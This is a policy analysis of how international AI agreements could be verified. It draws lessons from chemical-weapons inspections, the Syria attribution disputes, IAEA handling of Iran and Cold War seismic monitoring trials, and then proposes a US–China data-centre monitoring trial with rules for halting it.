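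Governments have preferred gentler procedures to challenge inspections. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples on British soil but did not demand an inspection in Russia. The right to demand one may still deter cheating, though that effect seems hard to measure. No government has used the right in almost thirty years, so the first demand would also look much more hostile than the treaty's drafters intended.

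Some treaties allow inspections that don't imply an accusation. Under New START, neither side had to give a reason for using its yearly quota of short-notice visits, so nobody could infer much from a single visit. An AI agreement could give each party a similar quota, but this has a drawback when the agreement is unequal. If the United States and China each had ten visits a year, China would have far more data centres to cover with its ten than the United States would.

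### Automatic triggers

Another way to avoid accusations between states is to let the monitoring system start the inspection process. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the April 2026 research sprint in Uppsala, proposes a new AI inspectorate that would work this way. The inspectorate would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with any information that data centres volunteered. An anomaly in computing would automatically give it the right to inspect.

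They argue that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator with a great power behind it. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain why states haven't used them for chemical weapons, because nobody has challenged states without such a protector either. A protector's own vote also matters little, since stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The great power's ability to retaliate outside the council, by cutting trade or aid, probably matters more. An automatic trigger would help with that because there would be no accuser to punish.

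With the trigger, governments would also vote on the rule for anomalies before they knew which country it would affect, so it would be harder to protect an ally. But the rule would need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997. Each revision would give governments another chance to adjust the threshold in their own favour.

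They don't specify how to calibrate the triggers, and even a low false alarm rate could cause many needless inspections. If the system checks 1,000 data centres every week, it makes 52,000 checks a year. With one false alarm per 1,000 checks, inspectors would visit compliant sites 52 times a year, probably mostly in the United States. The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors for all its work. If the verification body first asked owners about anomalies, and they could explain nine in ten with evidence, about five needless inspections a year would remain.

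Unequal sensors are a more serious problem. Suppose country A reports its data centres' power use every week, country B reports monthly, and a rise of 20% triggers an inspection. A site that draws 40% more power for one week would be inspected in A. In B, the same week would raise the monthly average by only about 9%, so B would escape inspection because it supplied worse data. The parties could require the same reporting interval everywhere and treat missing data as an anomaly. The rule on missing data would also have applied to the Russian monitoring stations that stopped sending data after the 2019 explosion.

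A violator could also prepare for the trigger by keeping its chips busy with pointless work for several months. It could then replace that work with a forbidden training run, and its power use would barely change. Automatic triggers therefore cannot replace random visits or tips, and would be most useful for starting an inquiry. If the owner's answer was unsatisfactory, the chemical weapons rule could apply, and an inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the board voted to stop it.

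### Naming the attacker in Syria

Inspectors may agree on what happened but disagree on who did it. Naming the party responsible is called attribution, and it caused the OPCW's worst disputes.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. New attacks followed, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission with a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible.

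The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the armed group Islamic State for two. The last of the four killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The investigators reported that impurities in the sarin matched chemicals from Syria's own stockpile. They had not visited the town because they considered it too dangerous. Russia, which was fighting on the government's side, objected to the lack of a visit and to the use of samples whose handling the investigators had not supervised at every stage.

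These were reasonable criticisms of the method, but Russia had cast its first veto against extending the mechanism on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. Russia said that the Council should read the report before renewing the mandate. In November, after the report, it vetoed two more proposals, one for an extension of only 30 days. The mechanism then closed, so although Russia could not change the investigators' conclusion, it prevented them from reaching any others.

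Britain then took the question to the OPCW's full membership, where nobody has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. The 82 were about 42% of the membership but 77% of the votes, again because abstentions did not count. Russia argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters replied that a ban on chemical weapons means little if nobody may say who broke it.

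The new team published its first report in 2020, on the attacks in Ltamenah. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote. Russia accepted neither step. A majority can remove a veto but cannot make the outvoted states accept the result. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes a similar trade-off in the treaty on cluster munitions. Its negotiators allowed voting so that no single state could block them, and 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

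### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels still held. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed its facilities a week later, before OPCW investigators had reached the site. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas. It had examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling.

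Two OPCW inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would point to the rebels, since only the government side had aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on an early draft, complained that the OPCW had removed important doubts from it. Military toxicologists had told the team that the victims' rapid collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. Leaked documents made these objections public in 2019.

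The OPCW ordered an inquiry into the leaks, and the inquiry reported in February 2020. It found that Henderson had played only a minor part in the investigation and that Whelan had left before most of the analysis took place, so neither had seen all the evidence. But the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality and did not settle how the cylinders had got to where they were found.

In January 2023 the attribution team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could identify. The team used 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, and simulations of how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. It also considered whether someone had staged the attack and found no evidence of this. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

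The 2023 conclusion is much better supported than the theory of a staged attack, which requires people to have moved the cylinders, bodies and chemical traces without any witness or image revealing it. Still, the doubters had a fair complaint about procedure. The public learned from leaks that experts inside the OPCW disagreed, then waited years for a full answer. Three powerful members had already bombed Syria over the attack, so the OPCW had good reason to show that it had not changed its report to suit them. If the 2019 report had included Henderson's calculations and explained why other engineers rejected them, readers could have compared his reasoning with theirs.

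Russia also used the doubts as a diplomatic weapon. In October 2020 it invited José Bustani, the OPCW head dismissed in 2002, to present them to the Security Council, but too few members voted to hear him. Bustani published his statement anyway, and his supporters could also say that the Council had refused to hear him.

### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

The IAEA leaves judgements about compliance to its board of governments. The board's resolution of 12 June 2025, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), made three separate findings:

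- Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
- The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
- The agency's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

The first finding concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The agency had concluded that the traces came from a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. None of the three findings was that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. In the report on which the board relied, the agency had said it had no credible indications of a continuing secret programme of that kind, but the resolution left this out.

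Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. A week into the war, Grossi told CNN that his report could hardly be a basis for military action, according to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*. According to The Jerusalem Post, an Iranian spokesman replied that this came too late and that the resolution had served as a pretext. A clearer resolution would probably not have stopped Israel, which must have prepared its attack well before the vote, but it would have made it harder to claim that the IAEA had found a weapons programme.

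The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi's report of 3 September, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes the failed talks that followed. Iran wanted to consider each inspection request separately, while the agency insisted that nobody could suspend the existing agreement. They also argued over a few pages describing the Fordow enrichment plant. Two inspectors had taken the pages to Vienna by mistake in May, and the agency had returned them. Iran withdrew its consent to both inspectors, and the agency denied any breach of confidentiality.

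In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA board kept returning to the subject. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* covers the board's November 2025 resolution, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) is the text of its next resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the September 2026 vote to refer Iran to the Security Council.

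| Date | What the board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demanded information on uranium stocks and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Repeated the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In September, one further member could not vote because it was behind on its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). The board's report to the Security Council was its first on Iran in 20 years. China and Russia, which voted against it, can veto any action by the Council. The UN committee that oversees sanctions was not working either, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

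By late November little had changed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The agency had last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It should normally check such material every month but had not done so for almost a year and a half. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the first attacks began.

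### Was the IAEA neutral?

Iran calls the September resolution a political tool. Together with Russia and China, it argued that the report to the Council had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. The sponsors replied, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the IAEA's statute obliges the board to report non-compliance. But they also acknowledged that the board had put off reporting at five meetings to give Iran time. If the board was obliged to report, it had still been choosing when to do so for more than a year. The delay makes the timing look political, although it does not show that the report lacked a legal basis.

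Iran also argues that the attacks caused the breakdown. At the November board meeting, its ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). This argument does not apply to the original finding, which predates the attacks. People often confuse the two disputes. The Arms Control Association's article dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the bombing. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* correctly separates them.

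Iran's argument is stronger on access. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran objected to repeated American threats against its nuclear sites and to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. If Iran told the agency where its uranium was and the information leaked, the attackers would have a target. The trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe here because the kind of attack Iran fears has already happened. Grossi's staff say that no technical obstacle prevents a visit, and they have offered to start gradually. That response would address an objection about safety at the sites better than one about leaks.

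The agency's staff handled this fairly well. They reported Iran's failures but denied that these justified a war, and Grossi repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. The board's record is more open to criticism. Its June 2026 resolution lists what Iran must do but never mentions that two states had bombed the sites the board wanted inspectors to visit. One of those states, the United States, sits on the board and helped draft the resolutions.

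The board has also treated similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. It had good reasons to be milder with South Korea than with Iran. South Korea reported the experiments itself and then cooperated, while Iran removed evidence and gave explanations that the agency did not believe. But the IAEA's statute does not define how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance, so Iran can claim that South Korea was treated more mildly because of its allies.

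An AI agreement should include rules for what happens if an inspected site is attacked. It could, for example, let the owner keep secret where it has moved its chips for a fixed period, if it gives inspectors a hash of its inventory each week. Inspectors could then detect any later changes to those records. The records could still have been false from the start, so inspectors would have to count the chips when they returned.

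### Separating facts from judgement

In Syria the dispute was about who may assign blame and what happens to dissent, and in Iran about a board of governments that applied an unwritten standard. An AI verification body could avoid much of this by giving each decision its own standard and its own decision-maker:

| Decision | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner to explain | An anomaly above the agreed threshold | The monitoring system |
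| Inspect | At least a 25% chance of a violation | The inspectors, unless three-quarters of the board object |
| Declare a violation | At least a 95% chance | A panel of experts from uninvolved states |
| Impose a penalty | A declared violation | The member governments |

The percentages are only examples, and the choice between them is political in Gallagher's sense. Suppose the body has ten cases, each with a 91% chance of being a violation, so about nine of the ten owners have cheated. The body would name none of them under a 95% standard and all ten under a 90% standard, including about one innocent owner. Before they know whose data centres are involved, governments should decide whether it is worse to miss violators or to accuse an innocent owner. Over the years, auditors could also check the estimates by seeing whether about nine in ten of the cases that analysts rated at 90% turned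 out to be violations.

The panel needs a third finding besides guilty and innocent, "unable to verify", for cases where evidence is missing. It would also have to say whether the owner had withheld that evidence. The IAEA board had such a finding about Iran in 2025 but put it in the same resolution as the finding of non-compliance, and many people heard only one accusation. Findings would be harder to misuse if the panel issued them in separate documents, each stating what it had not found.

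Experts who disagree should be able to publish their reasons with the finding, and the majority should answer them there. A government might tell a friendly expert to dissent every time, so dissent should not block a finding supported by a large majority of the panel, such as two-thirds. The same document should include the accused state's comments. The test ban treaty already gives an inspected state 48 hours to comment on the draft report and requires the organisation to attach the state's comments.

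Leaving penalties to governments lets powerful states protect their allies at the last step. The agreement can limit this by listing the consequences of a declared violation in advance. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections first and then the loss of access to the other side's markets. If the first step took effect automatically, a veto could delay the heavier penalties but not the extra inspections.

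## Starting when one side is ahead

A written standard of proof is useless until governments let somebody collect evidence, and they have to agree to this while their abilities are still unequal. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and some of its best satellites. It has little reason to share its monitoring tools with China, and China has little reason to let a stronger rival use them on Chinese data centres.

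### Why neither side wants to go first

A government that can already monitor much of the other side's AI activity gains less from an agreement to exchange information. Sharing its monitoring tools would also let the other side study how to evade them. It may prefer to wait and negotiate from a stronger position if it expects its lead to grow, but it should settle the terms now if it expects that lead to shrink.

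The follower worries that monitoring would reveal how far behind it is, and that a limit on AI would keep it behind. At first, though, a limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leader more, because the follower has fewer chips with which to reach the limit.

Each side also doubts that the other would keep its word, which AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls the assurance dilemma. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes without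 waiting for trust.

A simple calculation shows why the leader may be the harder side to keep in a scheme. Suppose each side opens some records every month, at a cost of 1 in exposed secrets, and if either stops, the other stops too. A side that withholds its records saves 1 now but loses the net benefit *v* of every later month. If it expects each further month to follow with probability *p*, it should continue as long as

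*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 1

If American records are worth 1.5 to China, *v* is 0.5 and China should continue when *p* is at least 67%. If Chinese records are worth 1.1 to the United States, *v* is 0.1 and the United States should continue only when *p* is at least 91%. China could lower the American threshold to 67% by adding something worth another 0.4 to the United States, such as extra visits.

Small first steps don't change these thresholds, since the drawbacks and benefits shrink together, but they do limit what the honest side loses when the other stops. The two countries' positions could also be the reverse of the example. American companies announce many of their largest data centres, so Washington may have more to learn from a Chinese list than Beijing has from an American one.

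The United States has another reason to start early. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. As the country with the most data centres, the United States would lose the most from a shutdown, so it would benefit the most from having the tools ready.

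### What each opening move asks of the leader

Both sides could switch on their monitoring at the same hour. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site within a month of each other. The leader has to accept as much intrusion as the follower, though it may gain less. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as equal. If each opened a tenth of its computing power to inspectors, the United States would open about seven times as much as China, by Epoch AI's estimates. If each opened five sites, China would expose a much larger share of its capacity. Equal numbers of sites are more practical for a trial, because neither side has to reveal its total first.

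The leader could instead open one of its own sites before the follower opens any. An American president would have to defend admitting Chinese inspectors before China had given anything in return. The exposure would be small if the site were an ordinary commercial one, and Chinese officials would see how intrusive an inspection is before they had to accept one. The offer should lapse if China does not open a site within, say, a month.

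Technical help requires the leading country to share knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous AI capabilities, so that each country can improve its safety separately. It notes that technical safety research on the most advanced AI is well established in the United States but newer in China. Chinese experts who had learned these methods could also judge whether an American test was fair. Helping uninvolved countries would be less controversial in Washington than helping China, and a verification body needs experts from those countries as judges and inspectors.

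The leader could also offer the follower something in return for accepting inspections, as six powers and the EU did when they gave Iran relief from sanctions. In AI the obvious offer is access to chips, but the leader would then give up part of the advantage it is trying to protect. Congress is moving in the opposite direction with its proposed ban on Blackwell exports, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends leaving export controls out of the talks altogether. The leader also could not take the chips back if the follower later expelled the inspectors. Renting out computing power would avoid this problem, but it would make China depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

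A trial period without penalties mainly requires patience. If analysts found something suspicious at a Chinese site, Washington could ask about it but could not use it to justify sanctions. A country planning to cheat could use the trial to learn what inspectors miss, so the trial should cover sites where a violation would bring little advantage.

The most promising start is probably a trial without penalties at an equal number of sites in the United States and China. The United States would open one site first and share the design of the monitoring equipment. Each of these concessions is small, and the United States could withdraw most of them if China did not respond.

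### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists ran a trial of this kind for twenty years before the nuclear test ban treaty. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed that only seismic waves could reveal a deep underground test, but they disagreed about how many tremors their proposed network would fail to identify. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives the Soviet estimate as 20 a year and the American one as 100. Each estimate suited the government behind it, because every unidentified tremor was a possible reason for an inspection on Soviet soil.

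Expert meetings continued until 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a result and that a permanent group should do the work. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data.

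American experts attended the first session in August 1976, and Soviet experts had joined by the fourth, in the summer of 1977. Experts from East and West Germany, India, Pakistan and Japan took part in these early sessions too. The conference also invited non-member countries such as Australia and Norway. A Chinese expert appears in the group's official 1986 photograph. The group decided by consensus, and more than 50 countries took part over the two decades. Its chairmen from 1976 were Swedish, first Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute where he worked.

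The group divided the data into two levels. For Level I, a station reported a few numbers for each tremor, such as its arrival time and strength. For Level II, it sent the full recording, only when another participant asked. This kept early exchanges small enough for telex machines, which sent 80 bits per second over the circuits of the world's weather services. It also let governments start with summaries and decide about the full recordings later.

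In 1984 the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament included a preliminary manual for data centres and instructions for a worldwide exercise, and three large trials followed.

| Trial | What the countries exchanged | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly Level I reports | Up to four experimental centres |
| 1991 | Level I reports and full recordings | Up to four experimental centres |
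| 1995–2000 | Data from a network planned to have 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations | One prototype centre |

Romney, Huszar and colleagues, in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, describe how the weather circuits carried reports from 37 countries. The four experimental centres were in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, so each superpower had a centre on its own territory and could compare its results with those of its rival and two other countries. The group moved to a single centre only in the third trial, after years of work on common methods.

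The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so seismologists could make embarrassing mistakes without wrongly accusing a government. Less advanced countries also learned the methods by taking part. In an AI trial, both sides could likewise measure permitted work, such as a training run a company has already announced.

AI inspectors will have more trouble getting data than the seismologists did, because earthquake waves cross borders whether or not a government cooperates, while readings from a data centre originate inside the building.

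### Why AI cannot wait twenty years

The group took eight years to reach its first large trial. It agreed to hold another in 1987, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament, and carried it out in 1991. If an AI inspectorate took eight years to prepare a trial, the chips it had planned for might be obsolete by then. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, and that the growth of AI capabilities requires faster progress.

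Part of the delay was technical and would not recur. The 1991 trial exchanged 3.1 megabytes a day, while today's test ban network handles 36 gigabytes, more than 11,000 times as much. A data centre's weekly power readings would be a small file by comparison.

The political delay is harder to avoid. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments did not conclude the treaty until 1996. Better instruments do not produce an agreement by themselves, but they let governments act quickly once the politics change. Ringdal (1996) reports that the third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. He gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies at the time. AI researchers could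 run trials from the start of negotiations.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to monitor each other. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats that agreement as a basis for wider talks on military AI. In May 2026 a summit in Beijing produced plans for a new government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington issued no parallel statement.

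They became more specific in September. After a three-day summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Few details of these plans were published.

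An incident channel is useful even though each government decides what to report and the other has no right to verify it. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could use the channel to ask whether the attack was deliberate before it retaliated. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller version, with a coordinating group, specialist subgroups that include industry, and a joint review after each incident. These reviews would get the two sides used to examining evidence together.

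In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Mittelsteadt's method of inspecting only the part of a system that releases a weapon would be one place to start, but neither military is likely to let the other inspect a real weapon soon.

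Outside government, people disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want a modest exchange of technical practices, not anything like an arms control deal. They also want senior officials to bring technical experts, because a meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled. IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to go further and prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a company blog post, argues that verification technology would let both countries do this without naive trust. The Center for American Progress thinks that researchers need time above all for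 the control of AI to keep up with its progress, and that the two governments can give them that time.

There is support in China too. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published a call for both governments to move quickly on the dialogue. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a speech in which Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favours that view. Xi could have meant monitoring by Chinese agencies, and the quoted words contain no offer to admit foreign inspectors.

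### Turning promises into claims that others can check

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published the joint Chinese and Western paper by Shih and colleagues. It draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together and how they could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to verify, but a claim such as "No training run at this site exceeded the agreed size in March" is specific enough to check.

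Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary. For the claim about March, they might work like this:

- With oversight-based verification, inspectors could visit the site, question the operator and read its records.
- With proof-based verification, the operator could supply mathematical evidence that its records are true, without revealing their contents.
- With infrastructure-based verification, equipment in the data centre could record how its chips were used or prevent them from joining in a larger run.

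Oversight could start soonest, since it needs mostly people and access, but it also exposes the most to a human observer. Proof appeals to a country that fears espionage. The Chinese scholar Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's data or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). That is true of some computations, but a proof about a declared run doesn't rule out undeclared ones. Infrastructure could detect undeclared runs within a site, if both sides trusted the equipment.

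Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both trust. They present this as preparation for more capable AI that may need more ambitious safeguards, and do not claim that a complete system is ready. Joint work on simple monitoring hardware would fit that aim.

Little research covers the relationship between the two governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what should happen after someone detects a violation. A small trial would force both governments to answer these questions.

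### A first year

In a hypothetical scheme, the United States and China each choose five commercial data centres with at least as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Neither side includes military sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites one analysis showing that outsiders can detect sites of this size, though smaller ones may be detectable too.

For each site, the owner declares its location, the number and type of chips, the maximum power use and any planned changes to the equipment. The owner also gives 30 days' notice of any training run above an agreed size, but does not disclose its code, model weights, customers or research plans. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that companies in both countries already have to report on their AI systems in some form, and that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

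Some of this information is less sensitive than it sounds. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. The argument is weaker for the dates of individual training runs. A rival could use those dates to guess when a new model is due, so only the joint office should receive them.

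The office is in Geneva and has 24 staff, ten from each country and the other four from Switzerland and Brazil. They measure power use with meters that both sides have examined, and count chips during visits. Every visiting team includes at least one person from Switzerland or Brazil. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* groups its export checks by where chips are, who uses them and what for. According to the paper, companies or regulators could introduce these checks within about a year, so the office could borrow some of them.

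| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both sides submit declarations. The office counts chips at one American site, then at one Chinese site. |
| 3–4 | Engineers install meters at these two sites and compare the readings with the declared work. |
| 5–12 | All ten sites send readings every week. Each side may request four short-notice visits. |
| 7–10 | Each side secretly stages ten false declarations to test the office. |
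| 11–12 | Swiss and Brazilian experts review the results, and the governments decide whether to continue. |

Each week both governments receive the same answer for each site, either "matches", "does not match" or "unable to tell". They also get a log of visits, late reports and questions, but not the readings. The public gets a yearly summary of how often the methods worked. A mismatch leads to a question through the office or the incident channel, and neither government may use it to justify a penalty.

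Before staging a false declaration, a government has to give the Swiss and Brazilian experts a sealed description of it. Otherwise it could be caught in a real violation and claim it was a drill. If the office detects 16 of the 20 false declarations, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That range is too wide to show that the office meets a standard such as 80%, but the engineers would learn from the four misses what to fix.

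The United States gives up a little more than China in this scheme. It opens the first site, pays for the meters and publishes the software that compares readings with declarations. In return it gets regular access to five Chinese data centres, which satellites cannot provide. The trial does not search for hidden sites, so both countries would keep using their own satellites to look for them.

### When to halt

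The parties should agree in advance on the signs that would halt the trial, because each will be tempted to excuse its own lapses and exaggerate the other's.

| Warning sign | What triggers a halt | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | Three of one side's five sites miss the same weekly deadline | A shared network failure |
| Refused inspectors | A host turns away an agreed visit, or its objections leave the office without a needed specialist | A fire or other danger at the site |
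| One-sided upgrades | A side changes chips, meters or shared software without notice | An urgent security repair |
| Leaks | Confidential readings appear outside the office | Publication by the site's owner |

The trigger for late data has to allow for ordinary failures. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of missing any weekly deadline for innocent reasons. Over the last 35 weeks of the year, a side with five sites would have a 97% chance of at least one late report, so a rule that halted the trial after a single late report would almost certainly halt an honest trial. If the failures are independent, the chance that three of the five sites are late in the same week at some point during those 35 weeks is about 0.3%.

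Either the inspected side or the inspectors can make upgrades. If an operator replaces its chips, the old power readings no longer show what normal work looks like, so the office has to count the chips and test the meters again. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends similar reviews after major updates to AI models, and new tests after any corrective action. When one side wants to improve the shared software, the office can run the old and new versions side by side for a month. The office cannot stop either government from secretly improving its own software, which is another reason to keep the readings in Geneva.

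Leaks need the quickest response, because nobody can recover a secret once a rival has it. The office should stop collecting the kind of data that leaked until it finds the source. It can make the source easier to find by wording each recipient's report slightly differently, so that a published copy points to one person or agency.

In a halt, both sides stop sending readings at the same hour, and the meters stay in place under seal. The office keeps its records, and the two governments have 30 days to discuss the problem. An official who opposes the scheme might leak something to stop it, and a halt with no end date would reward this. The trial should therefore resume after 30 days unless one government objects in writing and gives its reasons. Russia left Open Skies after the United States withdrew, and a fixed date for resuming would give both governments a chance to avoid a similar sequence.
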